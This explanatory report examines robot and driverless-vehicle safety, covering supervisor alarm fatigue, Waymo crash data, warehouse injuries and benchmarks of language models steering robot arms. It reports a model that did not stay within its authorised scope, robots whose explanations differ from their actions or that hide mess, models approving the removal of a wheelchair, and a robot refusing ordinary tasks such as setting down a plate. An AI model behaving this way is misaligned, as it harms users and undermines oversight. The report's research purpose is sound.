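| Errors in 10,000 actions | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

As the robot improves, its supervisor sees almost as many false alarms and far fewer real ones. Bainbridge made a similar point about reliable plants. Unless the monitor that raises the alarms improves along with the robot, the supervisor learns from experience that most alarms are false.

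The alarms still save the supervisor a lot of work. If each action takes ten seconds, watching all 10,000 would take almost 28 hours, but checking 109 alarms for 30 seconds each would take less than one. However, she may start to dismiss alarms out of habit. If she dismisses a third of the nine real alarms, she will catch only six of the robot's ten errors.

A less sensitive monitor could therefore do better. Suppose it catches only 70% of errors but wrongly flags 0.1% of correct actions. It would raise seven true alarms and ten false ones. If the supervisor took all 17 seriously, she would catch seven errors instead of six. A maker has to test the monitor and the supervisor together, because the result depends on how she responds to the alarms.

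### Waiting for the robot to ask

Companies that run driverless taxis and lorries mostly use their remote staff to advise a vehicle when it sends a request, while the vehicle continues to drive itself. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven American companies how this remote assistance works.

Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless taxi company, disclosed that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles each, too many for one person to watch at once. According to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, the staff answer requests and don't passively monitor live video.

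The number of staff on duty also limits how much help the cars can get. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each person on duty, so help can't average more than about 1.8 minutes per ride. Brooks claimed that remote staff used to assist San Francisco's driverless cars every couple of minutes. If Waymo's cars still needed help that often, staff would have to handle each request in less than six seconds, even with half the fleet parked.

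The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. May Mobility, one of the seven, replied that such numbers aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. This is a reasonable objection, since one car may request confirmation of trivial things while another requests help only when it is stuck. But the companies could publish the reasons for the requests along with the numbers. Markey has urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

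Waymo reported that signals take about 150 milliseconds each way to staff in the United States and 250 to those in the Philippines, who make up about half its remote workforce. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. At 30 miles an hour a car travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds, so a person in the Philippines sees the car more than three metres behind its actual position, and it moves further before their reply arrives. If the car has stopped, the delay hardly matters. A person who has just connected also needs time to understand the situation, probably far more than the network adds.

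Remote assistance is therefore safest when the vehicle can cope without an answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that if nobody responds to a request, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, in rooms where the company restricts phones and irrelevant conversation. By Bainbridge's standard, nobody could watch an uneventful video feed effectively for that long. Answering calls is more like an ordinary dispatcher's job, though staff get less practice when fewer calls come in.

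Remote driving depends much more on a fast connection. Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to ten miles an hour. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Tesla gave no figure for its own delay. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo says it has never driven its cars remotely on American roads. Some staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at two miles an hour, but the company says they have done so only in training.

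A remote worker who answers a car's question can also be wrong. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Every company had assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject advice to drive into a wall because its sensors detect the wall. But if it asks a person about something its software can't work out, it may have no independent way to check the answer.

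More seriously, a robot asks for help only when its software detects a problem. The Uber car's software detected nothing that would have prompted a call for help during most of the 5.6 seconds in which it was misjudging the pedestrian. Remote assistance can help when the software flags uncertainty about whether a road is closed, but not when it misclassifies a person in the car's path without flagging any uncertainty.

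### Where a supervisor is useful

The evidence is strongest against relying on one person to watch a reliable machine that can cause serious harm within seconds. Human approval is more useful when the person has time and some information that didn't come from the machine. If there is no time, as with a missile approaching a ship, people have to make their judgments beforehand.

Answering a robot's requests suits people better than watching for its mistakes, provided that the robot can wait safely. Enough vehicles now work this way to show that it is practical, but that doesn't show how safe they are compared with human drivers. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the vehicles' safety is due to the remote staff without knowing how many requests the vehicles make.

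Mistakes that a robot makes with high confidence need an independent check. If they are rare, inspecting a few finished jobs won't find many of them. If ten of a hospital's 10,000 deliveries were wrong, a random check of 200 would have only an 18% chance of including at least one of the ten. To have a 95% chance, the hospital would need to check about 2,600.

A human check would work better if it were done by someone who already has a reason to look. A nurse who takes a drug from a delivery robot's drawer can compare the label with the patient's chart before giving it. She is already handling the drug, she knows something about the patient that the robot may not, and the robot can't hurry her. She will still miss some errors, particularly if years of correct deliveries have taught her to expect the right drug, but she is much better placed to catch one than a colleague watching the corridor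 on a screen.

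## Whether robots with fixed limits are safer in practice

If human supervisors catch only some of a robot's mistakes, its limits have to prevent many of the others. Two kinds of robot have worked within written limits long enough to leave a useful injury record: driverless taxis, which operate only in certain parts of certain cities, and the machines that carry shelves around Amazon's warehouses. Neither record shows how the limits affect safety, because no similar robots have done the same work without them. The available studies compare driverless taxis with human drivers, and robotic warehouses with conventional ones.

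### Waymo and human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is Waymo's own research. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles that the company's taxis drove with nobody at the wheel. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

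Waymo applies the same method to figures it updates on its website. By June 2026, the figures covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

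The human rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate, but not the other two human rates. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them. It can't adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

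The 95% reduction depends on very few crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries over that distance, and Waymo's taxis had three. If the human rate is accurate, a standard calculation for rare events puts the true reduction between 85% and 99%. But Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report, so the count could rise.

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint paid for by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by motor insurers. It isn't fully independent of Waymo, since it uses the company's published mileage, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for such comparisons. But they and Riexinger counted crashes differently. Companies have had to tell federal regulators about very minor incidents that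 a human driver would never report, such as a parking barrier touching a car. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

By that test, driverless Waymos had 64 crashes in 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so the Waymo rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Waymos rarely ran into the back of another car, and there was no sign that they were hit from behind more often than other cars, which might happen if they braked erratically. Some kinds of crash were too rare for a useful comparison. For example, Waymos had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the interval ran from 62% lower to nearly four times as high.

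The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on which human drivers its taxis are compared with. In San Francisco, the company puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Their area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo's taxis seldom drove, and they don't add unreported crashes. Even with the lower human rate and Waymo's own higher rate for its taxis (0.67), the taxis had about half as many injury crashes per mile. This is only a rough check because the two sets of figures cover different years, but it suggests the choice of benchmark doesn't explain the whole advantage.

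Insurance claims are useful because they don't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles, which Waymo published. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared only with people driving recent cars, which have modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. The age of Waymo's vehicles therefore explains little of its advantage.

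Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo, so there were fewer people to hurt. Empty cars can't explain the reduction in crashes of all kinds, or the 93% reduction that Waymo reports for crashes that injure pedestrians. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A taxi that beats this average makes the streets safer than they are now, but it may still be worse than a sober, attentive driver.

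Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, a separate review by journalists of 45 serious crashes, supports the view that other drivers cause most of them. The crash that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a front wheel came off a taxi in Austin. No restriction on where or when the car could drive would have prevented it.

### Why deaths need more miles

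Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous fleet could drive many miles without one. As with the delivery robot's 3,000 faultless test trips, if a fleet has no deaths in N miles, we can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is below about 3/N per mile, because a fleet with that rate would have only about a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of driving N miles without a death.

If the human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, so 1.09 is a slightly demanding target. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles after one death, 578 million after two and 964 million after five.

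Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost reach the first of these distances, but people have died in crashes involving its taxis. In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a 27-year-old man died, according to the website Humanoid Liability. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, and a Waymo in the opposite lane then struck him, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low to give a statistically significant result.

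The national death rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, so it would be unfair to compare it with a count of every death in crashes involving a Waymo. The rate at which human drivers are involved in fatal crashes is a fairer benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 such drivers in 222 billion miles on comparable roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's taxis had been in two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 6% chance of so few. That would be encouraging, but would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

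More driving will improve the evidence, and Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. But the total combines many versions of the software, and the company keeps extending the area where its taxis may drive. A good record on city streets is therefore weak evidence that a new version is safe on a freeway.

### Failures at the edge of the limits

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that happened not to hurt anyone. CNN found hundreds of reports of robotaxis running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic or ignoring emergency road closures, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents. The better-documented cases show that a robot with written limits can fail because a limit is too loose, because the robot doesn't detect that it has reached the limit, or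 because its fallback does harm.

In October 2023, a fallback manoeuvre by a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, probably worsened a pedestrian's injuries in San Francisco. Another vehicle had hit her and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it, dragging her. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision because it clears the lane, but it was dangerous here because the software hadn't recognised where she was. Tighter limits on place, weather or speed wouldn't necessarily have helped, as the taxi was on the kind of city street it was built for. Cruise ended its driverless service that month and later reached a settlement with federal regulators over its failure to report the crash fully.

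Waymo's taxis broke a well-known traffic rule in Austin and Atlanta by driving past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The company recalled its software in December 2025 and said it had finished installing the correction on 17 November.

The remote worker's mistake that the NTSB found happened eight weeks later, on 12 January 2026, after a Waymo taxi in Austin had stopped for a school bus. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the taxi sent the worker the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the taxi drove past the extended arms. The software had detected enough to stop but couldn't confirm what it had detected, and its fallback of asking a person produced the wrong answer. It would have been safer to treat the bus as active until it moved off or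 its lights went out, though this would have caused some needless waiting. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake wasn't unique to robots.

The recall doesn't seem to have solved the problem. On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began examining whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

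Waymo had a similar experience on freeways, where it began offering driverless taxi rides in California in November 2025. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company suspended the service in May 2026 after taxis entered construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides in July. That autumn, three taxis drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless vehicles on freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets.

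Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes two causes from the June recall filing. The taxis sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, which is a failure of perception. They also sometimes put too much priority on avoiding other hazards, so a car might have noticed the cones and driven between them anyway. In that case the designers had given the limit too little weight when it conflicted with another goal.

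California's order replaced a limit that Waymo's taxis kept breaking, staying out of construction zones, with one they can hardly break, staying off freeways. A taxi needs only a map to avoid freeways, but to avoid construction zones it has to recognise cones that workers may have put out an hour ago. The new limit makes passengers' journeys longer. The order is consistent with Waymo's good crash record, since both the company and Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of their comparisons, and nobody was hurt in the construction zone near Burlingame.

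Some limits may be too loose. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi travelling at 17 miles an hour near a school in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out between vehicles, causing minor injuries. Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that NHTSA is examining whether the taxi was cautious enough, given the school and the children nearby. If a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at seven metres per second squared, it needs about 7.9 metres to stop from 17 miles an hour, but only 3.7 metres from 10. A lower speed limit outside schools at drop-off time would prevent some collisions that better perception could not, because no sensor on the car can see a child behind an SUV.

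Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, citing a local television station, reports that another Waymo stopped on railway tracks in San Diego in November 2026 as the barriers came down. Its two passengers got out, and the empty taxi reversed through a barrier. Breaking the barrier was probably the right decision by then. The local transit agency is investigating why the car stopped there.

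These failures do not outweigh the lower crash rates, but they suggest that companies should test a fallback in situations where the robot has misunderstood what is happening.

### Warehouse robots and the pace of work

Amazon's shelf-carrying robots have a much narrower job than a taxi. They move shelves around an area closed to workers and bring them to people at fixed stations, who pick out the goods. These people are unlikely to be run over, but the robots determine how quickly the next shelf arrives.

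University researchers Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied injuries at more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but a sharp rise in less serious ones, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries include broken bones and traumatic falls, according to *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), from George Mason University, Greenwood's employer.

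Changes in the pace of work could produce both results. Robots take over much of the walking and hauling, when people tend to trip or drop things, and people are left with the repetitive picking. According to George Mason University, automation can make warehouses two to four times as productive. Suppose a worker used to pick 100 items an hour and now picks 300. Even if a better-designed station halves the risk of strain per item, the worker's risk per hour rises by 50%.

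Whether fewer severe injuries justify more minor ones depends on how much worse the severe ones are. In an invented example, a conventional warehouse has 20 severe and 40 minor injuries a year. With robots, severe injuries fall by 40%, to 12, and minor ones rise by 50%, to 60. The total rises from 60 to 72, with eight fewer severe injuries and 20 more minor ones. The robots reduce overall harm only if a severe injury is more than 2.5 times as bad as a minor one. That seems likely for a broken leg compared with a sore wrist that heals in a week, but less so if the wrist never fully recovers.

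Other evidence conflicts with the fall in severe injuries. *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*, an article republished by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, cites company records obtained by the news organisation Reveal. They showed more serious injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others between 2016 and 2019. The article suggests that managers had raised quotas. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries, and of injuries that kept people off work, than its other sites. The company and the unions each have an interest in the answer. The sources may also define a serious injury differently, and Amazon chose which warehouses got robots, so those sites could have been more or less dangerous for other reasons.

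The study by Burtch and his colleagues is still a working paper, but it gives good grounds to doubt that a narrow task makes a robot harmless. A shelf-carrying robot can stay within every limit on its speed and location while the person beside it works fast enough to get injured. Bryson's view of responsibility fits this case well, since managers choose the quota. A warehouse that wants to prevent these injuries has to limit the pace of the whole station, including the worker, and accept some loss of output.

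### Homes, humanoids and weapons

Applying Waymo's percentages to a robot that makes beds would be a mistake, because a taxi does one job on roads with lane markings, signs and rules, whereas a home has none of these and its owner can rearrange it overnight. Home robots also have no safety record comparable to Waymo's. To show with 95% confidence that a home robot causes fewer than one serious injury in 10,000 years of use, a maker would need 30,000 robot-years without one, such as 10,000 robots working for three years. The maker would also need owners to report injuries. Driverless taxi companies must report their crashes to regulators, but only Waymo published the mileage Teoh and colleagues needed to calculate a crash rate.

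Humanoids can also fall, and they use their hands close to people. The warehouse study provides little evidence about either danger, because its robots moved on wheels and mostly kept away from workers.

Weapons should be compared by civilian deaths rather than total injuries, because an attack can be lawful and still kill people. No army has published such a comparison. Enemies also try to deceive a weapon's sensors, whereas most people who meet a driverless taxi want it to recognise them.

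## Whether learned behaviour can be kept within limits

Nobody will have 30,000 robot-years of home use to examine before generalist robots go on sale, so their makers have to show in some other way that a learned policy will stay within its limits. They can prove this for limits on distance, speed and force, but can offer only test results for limits that depend on what things mean.

### What a maker can prove

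Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that engineers usually define physical safety as staying out of a set of unsafe states. A state is a list of measurable quantities, such as the speed of each joint and the distance to the nearest person. If a designer can describe the unsafe states with an inequality, a runtime monitor can check every proposed movement against it.

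The rule v ≤ a(d − d_min), which keeps a robot at least d_min from a person who stands still, shows why such a proof works for any policy. The spare distance s = d − d_min can never shrink faster than a × s, so at time t it satisfies

s(t) ≥ s(0) × e^(−at)

The right-hand side never reaches zero. The argument holds for any policy, from a huge neural network to a random number generator, provided the sensors are accurate and braking is prompt.

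Some limits on force are simpler still. If the shoulder motor can exert at most 20 newton-metres, a hand half a metre away can't press steadily with more than 40 newtons, whatever the software commands. A moving arm can hit harder than it can press, so designers also limit speed.

### A list nobody can finish

Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what things mean. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of serving peanuts to someone who is allergic, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. A robot could do all of these slowly and gently, at a safe distance from everyone. A designer who wanted to rule them out with an inequality would need a state that includes who is allergic, which foods contain nuts and that babies can choke on whole blueberries.

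Listing the forbidden combinations is also impractical. A flat with 300 kinds of object has 44,850 possible pairs and almost 4.5 million groups of three. Nearly all are harmless, but somebody would have to find the exceptions, and the danger often depends on the circumstances. A robot can put bleach and ammonia in the same cupboard, for example, but mustn't pour them into the same bucket. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an earlier robot model, describes such common-sense constraints as "innumerable".

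*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that when roboticists were asked in 2009 about building in Asimov's laws, they objected that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models partly solve this problem, since a programmer can now put an English rule in a model's instructions. But nobody can prove that the model will apply the rule correctly in a particular setting, such as a kitchen.

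A designer can sometimes replace a semantic limit, such as a rule against serving peanuts, with a physical one, such as keeping the robot out of the kitchen. But the physical limit also prevents the robot from cooking dinner. An owner who wants it to cook has to trust its judgment about food, much as families trust a carer who has never seen a complete list of rules.

### Dangers beyond the immediate scene

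Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of generalist robots into three groups. One group is contextual hazards, which depend on the situation as well as the robot's position and movement. These range from collisions to the peanut and blanket examples above, with no sharp boundary between physical and semantic safety. Semantic mistakes tend to cause harm later, as when a blanket takes an hour to catch fire.

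Misalignment covers behaviour that violates people's values even though the user meant no harm. The robot may make a bad plan, such as switching off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance. It may also carry out a good plan badly, as when it crushes a bag of crisps while picking it up. Or the software may produce a sensible explanation while the robot does something else, which is a serious problem for any safety test that checks only the explanation. Sinha and colleagues also include deception, such as a robot sweeping rubbish under the rug.

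The remaining group consists of people who deliberately misuse robots or attack their software, and no set of defences can rule out every new attack.

### Tests of what models answer

Most safety tests question a model without moving a robot. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-driven robots risk enacting discrimination, violence, and unlawful actions*, gave language models descriptions of people and of tasks for a robot, then checked the answers for discrimination and for approval of harmful tasks. Every model failed in some way. Several approved of a robot taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or a cane. These answers are good evidence that a chatbot's ordinary safety training didn't carry over reliably to physical tasks, though the models are now several generations old and the answers don't show that a robot could have taken the wheelchair.

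Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test a wider range of physical dangers. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) turned American hospital injury reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short generated videos for ASIMOV-2.0. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. They also made 164 images with a stated limit on the robot, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and told each model to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

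The best models of September 2025 did worse as the questions came closer to a robot's job. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. Top models judged the effect of a proposed action correctly 74% of the time. In 56% of the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the last moment when the injury could be prevented. On the images, models pointed to at least one forbidden object 38.6% to 75% of the time. Many of these mistakes were about what a particular gripper could hold, which a model is unlikely to learn from ordinary web pages. Jindal and colleagues then trained a model on just 200 more examples, and it broke the limits less often than any major model they had tested.

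In the newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, the language model acts as a supervisor that gives jobs to a separate learned policy. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the supervisor has to refuse jobs that break operating limits, and trigger a protective stop if hardware fails or a person comes too close. It also has to withhold jobs that the policy probably can't do, and ask for human help when an instruction or scene is unclear. Supporters of bounded autonomy would give a robot much the same duties. Google DeepMind announced the benchmark in July 2026 alongside its Gemini Robotics 2 models, but its announcements include no scores for it.

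Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that Google DeepMind's new supervising model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes only once the area is clear. In a separate test of identifying when an event happens in a video, the same model was wrong by 0.96 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.2 metres a second covers more than a metre in that time, so a simple distance monitor is still the better safeguard against collisions. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport.

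### Tests on robots that move

A robot can harm someone even if its model gives good answers, so tests of actual movement are more persuasive. *HazardArena* (2026) reports trials with a real robot arm running π0, an early model from Physical Intelligence. The researchers trained the model only on safe tasks, then gave it dangerous instructions that required similar movements. It completed the dangerous tasks 39.6% of the time, compared with 46.0% for the safe ones. The model had learned how to hand things over but not what it shouldn't hand to a baby, and in the tests that involved handing something to a baby, it completed 82% of the dangerous tasks and 89% of the safe ones.

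Completion of dangerous tasks fell to 0.4% when examples of refusal were added to the training, while performance on safe tasks stayed about the same. This is encouraging, but the researchers warn against treating every unfinished dangerous task as a refusal. A robot might start to push a fork into a socket and fail only because it dropped the fork.

A newer benchmark, RoboRisk, covers general-purpose language models that steer robot arms directly. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested these models on 92 simulated tasks, each run three times, and 13 tasks with a real arm, each run once. Some instructions were harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others were harmless but had a dangerous route, such as moving a cup to a coaster on the far side of a laptop. In some tasks the danger appeared midway, as when a cat jumped into the laundry basket where the arm was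 about to put a dumbbell. In others the danger depended on something the user had said earlier, such as mentioning an allergy to pears.

The researchers also tested their own safeguard, which gives the model a written safety policy and has a second, faster model check its decisions. The second model reviews the task, then each proposed action, and finally any attempt to open the gripper or pour.

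| Model steering the arm | Harm in simulation | With the safeguard | Harm on the real arm | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 runs | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
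| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Harm here includes potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, and people judged each outcome. Without the safeguard, even the best models did something dangerous in about one simulated run in ten. Results improved greatly and consistently with the safeguard, which added less than 2% to the time per task for the two models on which the researchers measured the delay.

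The clean results on the real arm are weaker evidence than they look, because a robot that did harm in one run out of five would still complete 13 runs without harm about 5% of the time. The safeguard also depends on a learned model to recognise danger, so it can't provide the kind of proof that a distance monitor can. Sinha and colleagues foresee this difficulty and say that a guardrail for a general-purpose robot may need an equally broad understanding of safety.

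Caution can also make a robot useless. One commercial robot model in the study, the Dream API, did no harm on an adapted set of simulated tasks, but it completed them safely only 28.2% of the time. After a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it wouldn't put down a plate. With the safeguard, the four models that did no harm on the real arm each succeeded in 11 of the 13 tasks. All four failed to move a cleaver around a person's hand and to give someone a small knife. Refusing to pass a knife may be sensible in a laboratory, but a kitchen helper would eventually have to pass one.

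### Permission and recovery

A robot can also do something harmless that it has no permission to do, such as entering a restricted room to take a shorter route. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose measuring such actions separately from task success. Their benchmark counts unauthorised actions and assesses whether a robot keeps to its rules when its sensors degrade or its surroundings change. It also covers recovery from faults, behaviour after software upgrades, the speed of human intervention and the completeness of the robot's records.

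The benchmark measures recovery by more than whether the robot finishes the job. A robot that drops a box and retrieves it by reaching across a worker has recovered badly, even if the box arrives. In the group's earlier simulations, its monitoring layer blocked unauthorised actions far more reliably than it caught violations during execution, which shows why the two need separate scores. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the software design behind their benchmark hasn't completed peer review.

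Recovery also depends on detecting that something has gone wrong. Hansen and Xu report that Google DeepMind's supervising model, when shown video of a task, correctly identified which fifth of the task had been reached 57.4% of the time. It did better than the competing models they tested, but a robot that often misjudges its progress will sometimes repeat a finished step or move on from an unfinished one.

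General AI models have also had trouble staying within their permissions outside robotics. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Developers already steer robot arms with related models, so this is a good reason not to make a model's instructions the only limit on a robot. It doesn't show that a robot using such a model would escape its physical limits. Changing the model doesn't make a weak motor stronger or open a lock that needs a nurse's badge.

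### Making a robot ask

A robot can handle limits that nobody can list by asking for help when it is unsure. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known method, KnowNo, in *Robots that ask for help*. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a rule with a guaranteed success rate.

Suppose a maker wants a home robot to choose the right action at least 90% of the time, and has collected 99 past requests.

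1. For each past request, the model lists possible actions and gives each a confidence score. A person marks the right action.
2. The maker sorts the 99 scores that the model gave to the right actions, and takes the tenth lowest as the threshold. In this example it is 0.22.
3. For a new request, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.22.
4. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

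| Request | Scores | Actions kept | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring my glasses" | Reading glasses 0.85, wine glasses 0.10, sunglasses 0.05 | 1 | Fetches the reading glasses |
| "Bring my cardigan" | Blue cardigan 0.48, grey cardigan 0.41, coat 0.11 | 2 | Asks which cardigan |

If the new request is drawn from the same mix as the old ones, the score of its right action is equally likely to fall into any of 100 positions: below all 99 old scores, between two neighbouring ones, or above them all. Only ten of those positions are below the tenth-lowest score, so the robot keeps the right action at least 90% of the time, and either carries it out or offers it to the user. This guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, although the robot will then ask the user more often.

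A stricter target also means more questions. For a 99% success rate with the same 99 requests, the threshold would be the lowest score, so a single unusual request could determine it. If that score were 0.03, the robot would ask about both the glasses and the cardigan. Sinha and colleagues warn that too many questions can overwhelm the people who answer them.

The guarantee is an average over all requests, so it may hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose 5% of requests concern medicines. If the robot keeps the right action for 93% of the other requests but only 33% of those about medicines, it still reaches 90% overall. A maker can avoid this by calibrating separately for requests about medicines, but needs enough past examples of them.

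The method also relies on new requests resembling old ones, which they may no longer do if the owner moves house, gets a new prescription or has a grandchild to stay. The robot might then score the right action below 0.22 in a third of cases, and its success rate could fall to 67% while it appeared as confident as before. The method also needs the user to answer correctly, and people can make mistakes, as the remote worker did who misjudged the Austin school bus.

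Later researchers have tried to reduce these problems. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) had the language model consult reasoning from similar past cases before it scored its options, which reduced unnecessary questions. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the threshold while the robot worked. In a simplified version, a robot could raise its threshold by 0.001 each time it kept the right action and lower it by 0.009 each time it missed, so the threshold would settle only when misses made up one case in ten. This method adapts to gradual change, but it controls the long-run average, so the robot may make many mistakes just after a sudden change. It also requires somebody to tell the robot when it was wrong.

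Without such methods, current models question instructions far too rarely. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues gave models 6,069 instructions that the models should have questioned or declined, each with a picture of the scene. Examples include "Move that over there" and a request to put a keyboard inside a cup. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, questioned or declined 39.0% of them, while Google DeepMind's specialised Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 did so for only 16.5%. When an instruction could refer to several objects, models nearly always chose one without asking, and GPT-5.4 did so in all 420 such cases.

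Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.4 Mini questioned or declined 14.2% of the instructions with no extra reasoning and 9.8% with the most. Much of the problem seems easy to correct, since better prompts raised the specialised model's score to 93.6%. That score doesn't show that the model had learned when to ask, though, because every instruction in the set called for a question or a refusal, and a model that questioned everything would have scored 100%.

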